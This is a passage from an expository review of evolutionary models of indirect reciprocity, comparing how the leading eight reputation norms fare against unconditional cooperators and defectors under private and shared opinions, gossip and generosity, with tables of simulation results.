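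Sigmund found a similar problem with image scoring. If intended help sometimes fails, image scorers and unconditional cooperators can coexist, but random shocks eventually lead to a population of defectors. His title uses the economic term *moral hazard*, which means protection that encourages people to behave badly. He does not define it, but it fits here because generous people make defection profitable.

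Image scoring is especially fragile because ALLC can spread until defectors do as well as everyone else. If a fraction ε of intended help fails, ALLC, ALLD and image scorers all earn the same when the share of image scorers is c/((1 − ε)b). Above that share, ALLC earns the most, so in a population with few defectors it displaces image scorers until their share falls to this level. Under the Type 1 norms, ALLC stops spreading slightly before defectors do that well.

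Okada also says that cooperating with everyone may be undesirable because it benefits free riders. But ALLC can sustain image scoring as well as endanger it. Sigmund explains that image scorers can repair their reputations only by helping recipients with good ones, and ALLC players are such recipients. When 3 percent of intended help fails and no one misjudges anyone, a population of image scorers alone ends up with no good reputations, while an equal mixture of image scorers and ALLC has an average goodness of about 94 percent. Sigmund also mentions that this mixture can repel small groups of defectors in models where players learn more people's reputations as they get older.

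### Each norm against ALLC and ALLD

Hilbe and colleagues simulated a much longer period, in which norms could disappear and return. They ran eight contests, one for each of the leading eight norms, in which 50 players could follow that norm, ALLC or ALLD. Help benefited the recipient five times as much as it cost the helper. Each observer saw 90 percent of acts and mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, in 5 percent of those. Players tended to imitate others who earned more. New strategies appeared so rarely that each one either took over or died out before the next arrived.

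The table shows how often each strategy prevailed in the long run. It also shows what norm followers thought of each kind of player in a separate simulation with equal numbers of all three.

| Norm | Norm followers considered good | ALLC considered good | ALLD considered good | Time as norm followers | Time as ALLC | Time as ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% | 4% | 66% |
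| L2 | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% | under 1% | 11% |
| L3 | 90% | 96% | 31% | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| L6 | 50% | 50% | 50% | under 1% | under 1% | 100% |
| L7 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| L8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | under 1% | 50% |

Under L1 and L7, the population cycled: ALLC replaced the norm followers, ALLD replaced ALLC, and norm followers eventually replaced ALLD. A single ALLC mutant had a 9.7 percent chance of taking over an L1 population, compared with 2 percent for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. A single ALLD mutant then had a 67 percent chance of taking over the ALLC population. The return to L1 was slower because a single L1 mutant had only a 4.3 percent chance of taking over the ALLD population.

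ALLC is just as likely to take over an L3 population as an L1 population, with a 9.8 percent chance. But an L3 player has less than a 0.1 percent chance of replacing a population of defectors, so once cooperation collapses it almost never returns. The large difference between L1 and L3 in the table therefore comes from what happens after ALLC takes over.

Comparing L4 and L7 shows the cause, because they differ only in Norm(D,B,B). Under L4, but not L7, defectors repair their reputations by refusing to help one another, and norm followers then help them. L7 prevailed 24 percent of the time and L4 almost never, even though ALLC could take over both.

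Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, found the same weakness in social networks. In one version of their model, players learned a stranger's reputation from the stranger's neighbours and copied their own most successful neighbour. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person earns approval. These four norms began to lose to defectors when defectors made up 40 percent of the initial population, or 25 percent if players could copy the best strategy anywhere. The other four norms survived even when most players started as defectors.

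Podder and colleagues focused on ALLD as the most immediate threat to cooperation. They suggest that more benevolent invaders could be indistinguishable from norm followers, which would lead to lasting mixtures of the two. Such mixtures may be safer when people copy only their neighbours, because few people see how well a defector is doing and defection spreads slowly.

L2 was the only norm in Hilbe and colleagues' contests that could compete with both ALLC and ALLD. An ALLC mutant had a 0.2 percent chance of taking over an L2 population, while an L2 player had a 14 percent chance of taking over an ALLC population. L5, L6 and L8 also kept ALLC out, but L5 and L6 almost never replaced defectors, and L8 players did not cooperate. But even when L2 players see every act, their cooperation level falls below 70 percent once observers misperceive more than 5 percent of acts. L2 populations always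 recover from a single disagreement if no further errors occur, but recovery is so slow that new errors usually occur first.

Average cooperation, weighted by how long each strategy prevailed, was roughly 60 percent in the L2 contest and 30 percent in the L1 contest. In this setting, the stricter norm, L2, therefore produced more cooperation in the long run, although L1 produces more while everyone follows it.

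This advantage may depend on the small number of competing strategies. For b/c between about 1.5 and 5, L2 resisted both ALLC and ALLD, but a mutant that differed from L2 in one judgment could invade. The mutant judged a good donor to be bad for refusing a bad recipient.

Hilbe and colleagues also let new strategies appear more often. Populations with access to L1, L2 or L7 then spent considerable time in a mixture of norm followers and ALLC. Cooperation was highest when between 1 and 10 percent of strategy changes were random. Frequent random changes probably help by bringing back norm followers before ALLC has replaced them all. Defectors could still invade the mixtures with L1 and L7 by chance.

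### Can ALLC make a population better off?

Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) argued in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* that these mixtures can be an advantage. They simulated 100 players in a game in which help gave the recipient three times what the helper gave up. Each observer saw 1 percent of acts and mislabeled 3 percent of those, and 3 percent of intended help failed. Norm followers used one of five assessment rules, including those of L3, L6 and L7.

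Under L3 and L7, norm followers and unconditional cooperators (ALLC) coexisted and kept defectors out. The norm followers made defection unprofitable, while ALLC raised cooperation by helping people whom norm followers would have refused. Okada and colleagues found that cooperation in these mixed populations could be higher than under public assessment if help was valuable enough and new strategies appeared rarely.

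When 3 percent of attempts to help fail, ALLC can add at most about 3 percentage points to the cooperation rate that L3 achieves with public assessment. If everyone follows L3, about 97 percent of recipients are good and 97 percent of attempts to help them succeed, so people cooperate about 94 percent of the time. A population of ALLC would cooperate 97 percent of the time.

Some populations also lost cooperation altogether. The next table gives results after 100 generations for populations that began with only norm followers. The cooperation levels exclude runs in which fewer than half of donors helped.

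| Norm | Assessment | Runs in which cooperation survived | Cooperation in the cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | Private | 77% | 92.6% |
| L3 | Public | 100% | 94.2% |
| L7 | Private | 97% | 95.2% |
| L7 | Public | 100% | 94.1% |

In these runs, private assessment raised cooperation by about one point under L7 and lowered it under L3. The clearest gains came from simulations that began with equal numbers of norm followers and ALLC and no defectors. These simulations introduced no new mutants, so defectors could not appear later. They show how well a mixture can do without defectors, but not how long it would stay safe from them.

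Okada and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation under private assessment doesn't last indefinitely. Norm followers and unconditional cooperators (ALLC) earn almost the same payoff, so their shares drift until defectors can spread. Cooperation lasted longer under L7 than under L3.

L7 was also better at establishing cooperation. Okada and colleagues tried every possible starting mixture of norm followers, ALLC and ALLD, and on average populations reached lasting cooperation 76 percent of the time under L7 and 33 percent under L3. Roughly 15 percent of the population had to be norm followers for L7 to establish cooperation, compared with 40 percent for L3.

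Cooperation survived in 77 percent of Okada and colleagues' private L3 runs, whereas L3 prevailed less than 1 percent of the time in Hilbe and colleagues' contest. The models differ in several ways, but much of the gap is probably due to the length of time they cover. Okada and colleagues started with norm followers and checked after 100 generations whether cooperation had collapsed. Hilbe and colleagues calculated the long-run average, and a norm that cannot return after a collapse eventually makes up almost none of that average.

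Coexistence may be common in real populations too. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* finds in a theoretical analysis that several strategies coexist in every cooperative equilibrium. In its laboratory experiment, more than 75 percent of participants used strategies from the predicted set. These results support coexistence in general, but not necessarily coexistence with ALLC.

### When openness to ALLC is a defect

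Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) do not lower cooperation by themselves. A norm that lets them in is at a disadvantage if defectors are likely to enter next, and at a much greater disadvantage if norm followers cannot return afterwards. Both problems are hard to avoid in a single well-mixed population, where anyone may meet or imitate anyone else.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, tested this with far more competing norms. The 4,096 third-order norms reduce to 2,080 distinct ones, because swapping the names "good" and "bad" changes nothing. They used a supercomputer to calculate how easily each norm could replace every other in a population of 50, running about 550 million simulations of a million donation games each.

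In well-mixed populations, average cooperation stayed below 20 percent. L1, L2 and L7 could replace defectors, but ALLC could then replace these norms, directly or through other norms, with little or no payoff advantage. Defectors easily replaced ALLC. L2 resisted ALLC, but this protected it less here than in the three-strategy contest, because L3 and L4 could invade L2 and ALLC could invade them.

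The results changed when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their own group and usually imitated its members, but occasionally imitated an outsider. With all third-order norms available, almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates. L1 and a close variant were the most successful norms.

ALLC did not take over because a few groups of defectors always remained. These groups presumably kept exposing the others to defection. If someone in an ALLC group imitated a defector from elsewhere, defection would soon spread through that group, while a group that followed L1 would usually resist. Cooperation failed when the population had too few groups to maintain this variety.

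L1 therefore did best in the grouped populations even though ALLC can invade it. L2 and L5 were rare there because Type 1 norms replaced them.

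## Does the conflict remain when everyone shares the same opinions?

Under public assessment, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) cannot invade any of the leading eight norms in the donation game, no matter how valuable help is. All eight norms also approach full cooperation as errors become rare. So when everyone shares the same opinions, a population can cooperate at a high level and still resist ALLC, however observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

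### Why the upper limit disappears

When opinions are shared, norm followers never refuse to help a person whom others think well of. Under private assessment, such refusals let ALLC invade the Type 1 norms (L1, L3, L4 and L7). If Dev thinks badly of Gus, so does everyone else, so Dev refuses to help Gus, saves c and keeps his good name with everyone. Finn, the unconditional cooperator, helps Gus. Type 1 observers approve of that too, so Finn also keeps his good name, but he loses c and gains nothing.

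Suppose the public label is wrong with a small probability e and there are no action errors. Under L3, everything a norm follower does earns a good label unless the observer makes a mistake, so norm followers are good with probability 1 − e. The same is true of ALLC. The average payoffs are:

- Norm followers: (1 − e)(b − c)
- ALLC: (1 − e)b − c

Norm followers earn ec more, whatever the value of b. Under L5, Finn loses his good reputation when he helps Gus and goes without help once before he regains it, so he falls behind by about e(b + c). The table gives payoffs for b = 3, c = 1 and 1 percent assessment errors.

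| Norm and assessment | Norm followers | ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| L3, private | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| L3, public | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| L5, public | 1.98 | 1.94 |

Under L3, ALLC earns the same whether or not everyone shares the same opinions. Sharing opinions helps only the norm followers, who no longer lose their good reputation by refusing to help people whom others consider good.

### Why disapproval costs no cooperation

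A good norm follower never intends to help a bad recipient. When everyone agrees about who is bad, observers never see a norm follower help a bad recipient unless an intended refusal accidentally turns into help. Without such errors, observers apply the pivotal judgment, Norm(C,B,G), only to mutants, so changing it from good to bad does not affect norm followers' reputations or how often they help one another.

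Under public assessment, the two norms in each of the four matched pairs (L1 and L2, L3 and L5, L4 and L6, L7 and L8) thus have the same cooperation level. The stricter norms lose cooperation under private assessment because observers also apply the pivotal judgment to norm followers who disagree with them about the recipient.

### What a good reputation is worth

Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact stability conditions for all third-order norms under public assessment, at any error rate. Their method is to calculate how much more a person with a good reputation will earn in the long run than a person with a bad one. Call this difference V. In words, it is

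V = (b × extra help received − c × extra help given) / (1 − s).

The numerator compares a good person with a bad person over one turn as recipient and one as donor. The term s measures how long a reputation lasts. It is a good person's chance of being labeled good after their next turn as donor, minus a bad person's chance.

Under L3 and L6, observers ignore the donor's earlier reputation, so s is zero. Everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, so good and bad donors help equally often. V is then exactly b, which confirms the earlier estimate that losing a good reputation lowers a player's payoff by about b.

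Now consider a donor deciding whether to help. Let p(C) be the chance of a good label after helping, and p(D) the chance after refusing. Helping pays if

[p(C) − p(D)] × V > c.

The donor and the recipient can each be good or bad, which gives four situations. A norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when its action rule prescribes the more profitable act in all four.

When a good donor meets a bad recipient, p(C) and p(D) are equal under the Type 1 norms, so the left-hand side is zero and refusing is more profitable at every b. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, helping lowers the chance of a good label, so refusing is better still. All eight norms therefore have a lower limit on b/c but no upper limit. Below the lower limit, people do better by refusing recipients they should help.

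When errors vanish, the leading eight meet the conditions for any b above c, and 16 further norms meet them for b above 2c. No other norms with fixed labels are both stable and fully cooperative. In both groups, the pivotal judgment can take either value.

The conditions also imply that the upper limit on b/c would return if observers sometimes condemned a good donor for refusing to help a bad recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues allow such probabilistic rules. Suppose observers approve of all help but condemn this refusal with probability x. If errors are otherwise rare, V is still b, so a good donor gains by helping a bad recipient when xb > c. The norm is then stable only when b/c is below 1/x.

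If x is one half, the limit is 2. This matches the Type 1 limit under private assessment with rare assessment errors and no action errors, where nearly everyone condemns about half of a norm follower's refusals. If observers condemn help for bad recipients, there is no upper limit at any x. A strict pivotal judgment therefore protects a norm when people sometimes suffer for refusals that the norm requires, as can happen when people disagree privately.

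### When errors are common

Frequent errors raise the lower limit but do not create an upper one. Glynatsi and colleagues consider three kinds of error: assessment errors at rate e, intended help that fails at rate *a*, and refusals that observers mistake for help at rate m. For both L3 and L6, the norm is stable when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e)(1 − *a*)(1 − m)].

If all three rates are 10 percent, this limit is about 1.54.

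The next table compares public and private assessment for all eight norms, with a 10 percent assessment error rate and no other errors. The figures for public assessment follow from the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues and cover every alternative action rule, while the ranges for private assessment cover only ALLC and unconditional defectors (ALLD).

| Norm | Private cooperation | Private stability range | Public cooperation | Public stability range |
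|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83% | 1.3 to 2.2 | 91% | above 1.28 |
| L2 | 64% | 1.6 to 5.0 | 91% | above 1.28 |
| L3 | 82% | 1.4 to 2.2 | 90% | above 1.25 |
| L5 | 64% | 2.6 to 6.1 | 90% | above 1.25 |
| L4 | 77% | 1.6 to 2.2 | 90% | above 1.25 |
| L6 | 50% | none | 90% | above 1.25 |
| L7 | 73% | 1.2 to 1.9 | 89% | above 1.14 |
| L8 | 28% | 6 to 16 | 89% | above 1.14 |

The large differences between norms under private assessment almost vanish when everyone holds the same opinions. L8's cooperation rises the most, from 28 to 89 percent, and L6, which had no stability range, now has the same one as L3.

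Glynatsi and colleagues also fixed b/c at 1.25 and varied the error rates. L7 remained stable over the widest range of errors. With assessment errors alone, their formulas imply that L7 is stable up to an error rate of nearly 15 percent, L3 and L6 up to 10 percent, and L1 and L2 up to about 9 percent. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever he does. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, which gives people more reason to protect a good one.

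L3 and L6 had identical stable regions, which was surprising because many earlier simulations had found L6 to be the most successful of the eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that L6 does well because mutants lose more under it. They compared the norm followers' payoff with the average payoff of all 15 mutants when help cost 20 percent of its benefit and when it cost 60 percent. The gap was larger under L6 in both cases. ALLC, for example, earns less than the norm followers by about ec under L3 and e(b + c) under L6.

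Strictness reduces cooperation here only when an observer mistakes a refusal for help. If the refusal was justified, the observer will condemn the donor under L6 but not under L3. The reduction is small, however. With all three error rates at 10 percent, the equations give cooperation levels of about 76 percent under L3 and 74 percent under L6. The mistaken label does not lead to further disagreement, because everyone shares it.

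### A million norms in three kinds of dilemma

In the donation game, then, a population with shared opinions has little reason to prefer a strict pivotal judgment to a lenient one. Peña and colleagues found a reason by studying other games. In their model, two people act at the same time, and one observer judges both and tells everyone else. Four payoffs define each game:

- R for each person if both cooperate (in this section, R no longer stands for the help a mutant receives)
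- S for a person who cooperates while the partner defects
- T for a person who defects while the partner cooperates
- P for each person if both defect

| Dilemma | Order of payoffs | When cooperating pays in a single game |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Never |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | Only if the partner defects |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Only if the partner cooperates |

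The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Peña and colleagues included only games with 2R > T + S, so that two players have the highest total payoff when both cooperate.

Observers in this model may also consider what the partner did. An assessment rule then has 16 entries instead of eight, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Combining these with the 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 norms. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" changes nobody's behaviour, so only 524,800 of the norms are distinct.

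Peña and colleagues gave each norm two scores. The *cooperation index*, which does not depend on the payoffs, is the probability that a randomly chosen norm follower cooperates once reputations have settled. The *stability index* is the share of possible payoffs for which norm followers earn strictly more than mutants with any of the other 15 action rules. They estimated this share from 1,000 random sets of payoffs for each of the three kinds of dilemma and averaged the results. In the main analysis, 2 percent of attempts to cooperate failed and 2 percent of labels were wrong.

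### Consistent norms

A group of 1,024 norms scored high on both measures and were clearly more stable than all the others. Under all of these norms, a good person cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Their assessment rule is also *consistent* with their action rule, meaning that as long as the partner also follows the norm, observers give a good label to exactly those who act as the action rule prescribes.

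Consistency fixes eight of the 16 entries. The other eight apply only when the partner has broken the norm, and they can take any value, so each action rule has 2⁸ = 256 consistent assessment rules. Four action rules have the first feature. They differ in whether a person with a bad reputation cooperates only with good partners, only with bad partners, with everyone, or with no one. Four times 256 gives the 1,024 norms.

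Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. L1 and L4 fail only on the pivotal judgment, because good donors must refuse to help bad recipients but observers also approve of good donors who do help them. L3 and L7 fail on this judgment and one other. L5 and L8 have the strict pivotal judgment but fail on the judgment of a bad donor who meets a bad recipient.

Consistency is also why norm followers have a better reputation than any mutant under public L2 and L6. Peña and colleagues proved that every consistent norm has this property if attempts to cooperate never fail. Under any inconsistent norm, at least one mutant has a reputation at least as good as the norm followers'. Under L1, for example, ALLC has the same reputation as norm followers.

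Under the other two action rules, a person with a bad name can regain a good one by defecting against everyone. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, where people restore their standing by showing hostility. Such norms are stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts, but in prisoner's dilemmas only if 2R > T + P. In the donation game this means b > 2c, the same condition that Glynatsi and colleagues found for their 16 additional norms.

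The group of 1,024 remained distinct when Peña and colleagues varied the rate of failed cooperation from 0 to 10 percent and the rate of assessment errors from 1 to 10 percent.

### Why ALLC invades some norms in stag hunts

The next table shows the share of games in which each of the leading eight is stable when attempts to cooperate never fail and assessment errors are very rare.

| Norm | Pivotal act | Prisoner's dilemmas | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
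|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | All | All | None |
| L2 | Bad | All | All | All |
| L3 | Good | All | None | None |
| L4 | Good | All | Two thirds | None |
| L5 | Bad | All | None | All |
| L6 | Bad | All | Two thirds | All |
| L7 | Good | All | None | None |
| L8 | Bad | All | None | All |

The last column depends only on the pivotal judgment. Suppose Dev and Finn both have good reputations and each meets a partner with a bad one. Under all eight norms, the bad partner cooperates to make amends. Dev defects, as the norm requires, and earns T, while Finn cooperates and earns R.

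In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, so Dev gains by following the norm. In a stag hunt, R is larger, so punishing his partner lowers Dev's payoff. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers approve of Finn's cooperation, so he earns more than Dev and keeps an equally good reputation, which lets ALLC invade in every stag hunt.

Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, observers condemn Finn. His next partner will probably be good and will defect against him while he cooperates, so he earns S. Over the two games Finn earns R + S and Dev earns T + R. Dev is ahead by T − S, which is positive in all three kinds of dilemma.

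For example, with R = 1, T = 0.6, P = 0.3, S = 0 and 1 percent assessment errors, ALLC players earn about 0.004 more per game than norm followers under L3, but about 0.006 less under L6.

Type 1 norms have a similar problem under private assessment. In both cases, norm followers lose more by refusing than they save. The loss comes from the game itself in a stag hunt, and from other people's disapproval in the donation game with private assessment.

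However, ALLC is less dangerous in a stag hunt. If everyone cooperates unconditionally, a rare defector earns T, which is less than the R that the others earn, so defectors cannot spread. Cooperation is at risk only if the same people also play prisoner's dilemmas or snowdrift games and cooperate unconditionally in those too.

### Why only L2 is stable in every dilemma

L5, L6 and L8 resist ALLC everywhere but can fail in snowdrift games, where cooperating with a defector earns more than defecting (S > P). Under these norms, two people with bad reputations both defect when they meet, and each earns P. A mutant who cooperates with everyone when its own reputation is bad would earn S instead.

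Observers approve of both acts under L5 and condemn both under L8, so the mutant's act does not affect its reputation, and it invades in every snowdrift game. Under L6, observers condemn the mutant for cooperating, and it needs one more game to recover. It earns 2S over the two games, while a norm follower earns P + R. The mutant therefore invades only if 2S > P + R, which holds in a third of snowdrift games.

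People who follow L2 cooperate with everyone when their own reputation is bad, which Peña and colleagues call *contrition*. When two L2 followers with bad reputations meet, both cooperate, earn R and regain good reputations, so they each earn 2R over two games. A mutant who defects instead earns T, keeps its bad reputation, and then earns S when a good partner defects against it. Since 2R > T + S in every game in the study, the mutant does worse. L1 resists such mutants in snowdrift games for the same reason, but it fails in stag hunts because of its pivotal judgment.

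Peña and colleagues generalised this result by eliminating norms step by step. They began with the 114,688 norms under which nearly everyone is good and cooperates when errors are rare. Of these, 12,800 resist ALLD in every dilemma, and 4,608 resist both ALLD and ALLC. Only 256 also resist all other mutants, and these are exactly the consistent norms that require contrition. L2 is the simplest of them because its observers ignore what the partner did.

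L2's advantage over L6 may matter less than this result suggests. The mutants that invade L6 gain only when two people with bad reputations meet. If 1 percent of people have bad reputations, this happens in about one game in 10,000, so chance could easily outweigh selection in a population of realistic size. The stability index still counts such a mutant as a successful invader. ALLC's advantage over Type 1 norms in stag hunts is larger, because it arises whenever a person with a good reputation meets one with a bad reputation.

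The result also depends on people using one norm for every game. Peña and colleagues note that a population could instead use L3 in prisoner's dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts, and be stable in each. But everyone would then have to recognise which game they were playing and switch norms together, which isn't necessary with L2 because it works in all three games.

### What shared opinions make possible

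When everyone shares the same opinions, strictness towards ALLC need not reduce cooperation. L1 and L2, which differ only in the pivotal judgment, produce equally high cooperation, and L2 also resists ALLC in stag hunts. The conflict between cooperation and resistance to ALLC therefore depends on people disagreeing about one another.

Peña and colleagues leave private assessment to future work, and it would probably change their ranking of norms. L6 has the second-highest stability index of the leading eight in their study, but it cannot keep defectors out when opinions are private. Consistency protects people who follow the norm only if observers share their opinion of the recipient.

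## Can a population have both if private opinions are brought into agreement?

Complete agreement removes the conflict between cooperation and resistance to unconditional cooperators (ALLC), and partial agreement also helps. As private opinions become more alike, norms that approve of the pivotal act resist ALLC at higher benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c), and norms that disapprove of it produce more cooperation.

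### Measuring agreement

Murase and Hilbe describe agreement with two quantities. The first, h, is the probability that a randomly chosen observer thinks well of a randomly chosen person, which is the same as average goodness. The other, h_G, is the probability that Ana thinks well of Ben given that Carla does. If opinions are unrelated, knowing Carla's opinion doesn't help predict Ana's, so h_G = h. If everyone has the same opinions, h_G = 1.

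It is also useful to know the probability that Ana thinks well of Ben given that Carla thinks badly of him, h_B. This follows from the other two, because Ana and Carla are equally likely to disagree in either direction:

h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B.

With unrelated opinions h_B = h, and with shared opinions h_B = 0.

### Why no norm is stable when opinions are independent

Opinions are independent when only one person sees each act. Murase and Hilbe proved that, in this case, a norm cannot be strictly stable if people following it help some recipients and refuse others.

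Suppose a mutant helps a fraction p of the people it meets. It may choose them by any method, but an observer's opinion of a recipient has nothing to do with the mutant's choice. To the observer, the people helped are a random sample. Helping therefore earns a good label with some fixed probability x, and refusing earns one with another fixed probability y. The mutant's goodness is y + p(x − y). Norm followers help those they think well of, so the mutant's average payoff is

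by + p[b(x − y) − c].

This is a straight line in p. If it slopes upward, the mutant earns most by helping everyone, and if it slopes downward, by helping no one. Norm followers help at a rate somewhere in between, so either ALLC or unconditional defectors (ALLD) earn more than they do. If the line is flat, all mutants earn the same as norm followers and can spread by chance.

Simple Standing (L3) shows how this works. Let observers mislabel 2 percent of acts, with no action errors. A donor gets a good label 98 percent of the time, unless he refuses someone the observer thinks well of, in which case he gets one 2 percent of the time. With independent opinions, the chance of such a refusal is h(1 − h), so

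h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h).

The solution is h = 0.875. A player gets a good label with probability 0.98 after helping and 0.14 after refusing, so a player who helps with probability p earns 0.14b + p(0.84b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, ALLD earns 0.28, norm followers earn 0.875 and ALLC earns 0.96. The highest earner is ALLC when b/c is above 1.19 and ALLD when it is below.

A person who ignored reputations and helped a random 87.5 percent of recipients would also earn 0.875. Murase and Hilbe point out that norm followers cannot tell such a person from another norm follower, however common these random helpers become. They extend this to third-order norms, reputations with more than two levels, and norms that also update the recipient's reputation.

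However, the proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so it does not rule out a stable mixture of several, such as the mixtures of L3 and ALLC that keep defectors out in some models. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether those mixtures would withstand a wider range of mutants.

### How much agreement is enough

When opinions are correlated, a donor's own opinion of a recipient helps him predict how observers will judge him. Under L3, helping someone he thinks badly of pays if h_B(1 − 2e)b > c, which is the earlier condition for L3 with h_B in place of q. Helping someone he thinks well of pays if h_G(1 − 2e)b > c. Norm followers do best when it pays to help only the people they think well of, which gives the stability range

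1/[(1 − 2e)h_G] < b/c < 1/[(1 − 2e)h_B].

With independent opinions, h_G and h_B are equal and the range is empty. As agreement rises, the two limits move apart. The table uses the same 2 percent error rate. The ranges cover every mutant that judges others by the same assessment rule but uses a different action rule.

| h_G under L3 | Cooperation | Stability range of b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (independent opinions) | 87.5% | None |
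| 90% | 89% | 1.16 to 1.23 |
| 95% | 94% | 1.10 to 1.45 |
| 98% (everyone sees every act) | 96% | 1.06 to 2.1 |
| 99% | 97% | 1.05 to 3.1 |
| 100% (shared opinions) | 98% | Above 1.04 |

As opinions come into agreement, cooperation rises steadily, but most of the gain in resistance to ALLC comes when agreement is nearly complete. The upper limit depends on whether people agree about the few with bad reputations. People can agree 98 percent of the time about who is good and still disagree on half of the bad opinions they hold.

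Stern Judging (L6) needs agreement for a different reason. Observers who think badly of the recipient condemn help, so helping someone the donor thinks well of pays only if

(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2e)b > c.

If h_G is one half, as it is under L6 even when everyone sees every act, this condition never holds and defectors invade. If h_G is higher, the condition holds for a large enough b. ALLC cannot invade at any b/c as long as h_B is at most one half, because helping someone the donor thinks badly of then loses at least as much approval as it gains. More agreement therefore makes L3 more resistant to ALLC, and gives L6 the cooperation and the resistance to defectors that it lacks.

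Murase and Hilbe did not test mutants with a different assessment rule, but they suggest that such a mutant might invade if its rule led to greater agreement. They also expect agreement to be harder to reach in larger groups, which would limit the size of group in which indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation.

### Gossip

People can reach agreement by talking. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), each observer judges each donor by one act towards a randomly chosen recipient. The observers then gossip for a period before making a new set of observations.

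In one version of gossip, everyone consults a random peer about a given person in each round and adopts the peer's opinion. This makes opinions more alike, because two people sometimes end up with copies of the same opinion. It doesn't change the average share of people who think well of that person, since every opinion is equally likely to be copied. Gossip therefore improves the reputation of norm followers, who now refuse fewer people others think well of. It has no direct effect on the reputation of ALLC or ALLD, whose actions don't depend on what they think of others.

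In a population of N people, the chance that two of them copy the same person is 1/N per round. The useful measure of gossip is thus the number of rounds divided by N, called τ. Agreement follows the formula

1 − h_G = (1 − h) × exp(−τ).

Combining it with the conditions above gives the following results, again with 2 percent assessment errors and no action errors.

| Gossip τ | L3: cooperation | L3: stability range | L6: cooperation | L6: stability range |
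|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | None | 50% | None |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.14 to 1.27 | 55% | Above 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 1.09 to 1.50 | 66% | Above 2.1 |
| 1 | 97% | 1.05 to 2.9 | 94% | Above 1.09 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.04 to 21 | 98% | Above 1.04 |

Gossip raises both cooperation and resistance to ALLC. At τ = 0.3 the trade-off remains, since people cooperate far more under L3 than under L6, but ALLC can invade L3 at any b/c above 1.5. At τ = 1, L6 produces nearly as much cooperation as L3 and has no upper limit on the b/c at which it resists ALLC, so a population can have both if it uses L6, the stricter norm.

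However, this requires a lot of gossip. In a population of 100, τ = 1 means that everyone consults 100 peers about every other person between one set of observations and the next. At b/c = 2, L6 becomes stable at about τ = 0.32, or 32 peers consulted about each person.

A common source is more efficient. In the other version of the model, each observer consults the same designated person with probability Q. Two observers are sure to agree if both consult that person, which happens with probability Q². Kawakatsu and colleagues show that the two versions are mathematically equivalent when exp(−τ) = 1 − Q². At b/c = 2, L6 is therefore stable if slightly more than half of observers consult the same person, and at b/c = 5 a third is enough.

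Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the minimum amount of gossip needed, assuming that ALLC and ALLD were the only competitors. Murase and Hilbe obtained the same minimum for L6 against mutants with any action rule. *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024) reports that the population has to gossip for longer if people sometimes pass on the wrong opinion by accident. Deliberately false gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether it flatters or disparages people and on how strong the bias is.

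How widely opinions are shared also matters. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into equally sized groups, with full agreement inside each group. As the number of groups rises, average reputation falls quickly, and defectors can eventually invade populations that use Stern Judging or Shunning. They cannot invade under Simple Standing, however many groups there are.

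This comparison favours Simple Standing (L3) because it considers only defectors. Two groups of equal size produce the same overall agreement as gossip with τ of about 0.69. By the equations above, ALLC can then invade L3 when b/c exceeds 2.2, while L6 has no such upper limit on b/c. Under L3, two groups that each agree perfectly among themselves are therefore almost as open to invasion by ALLC as a population in which everyone observes every act and nobody gossips.

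### Generosity

People could also respond to disagreement by being more forgiving. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes two ways to do this. Dev might sometimes help someone he thinks badly of (action generosity) or approve of someone the norm tells him to condemn (assessment generosity).

Action generosity adds help directly, so it can raise cooperation while everyone practises it. But Murase and Hilbe's analysis implies that it cannot be strictly stable under a second-order norm. A donor's payoff is linear in the probability that he helps people he thinks badly of, so either an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) or a donor who never helps them does at least as well as one who helps them occasionally.

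Assessment generosity can create disagreement because observers may forgive different people. Suppose everyone follows L3 and sees every act, assessment errors are rare, and there are no action errors. Suppose also that each observer independently forgives one in five donors whom the norm condemns. When Dev refuses to help someone in good standing, about a fifth of the population thinks well of him and the rest do not. Without generosity, nearly everyone would have agreed that he was bad.

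With the resulting chain of refusals included, the stability range is about 1.25 to 1.95, compared with 1 to 2 without generosity. The lower limit rises because observers forgive defectors too. The upper limit falls slightly because the new disagreements cause more refusals that some observers condemn. Cooperation hardly changes. In this setting, independent forgiveness therefore improves neither cooperation nor resistance to ALLC.

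### Finer-grained reputations

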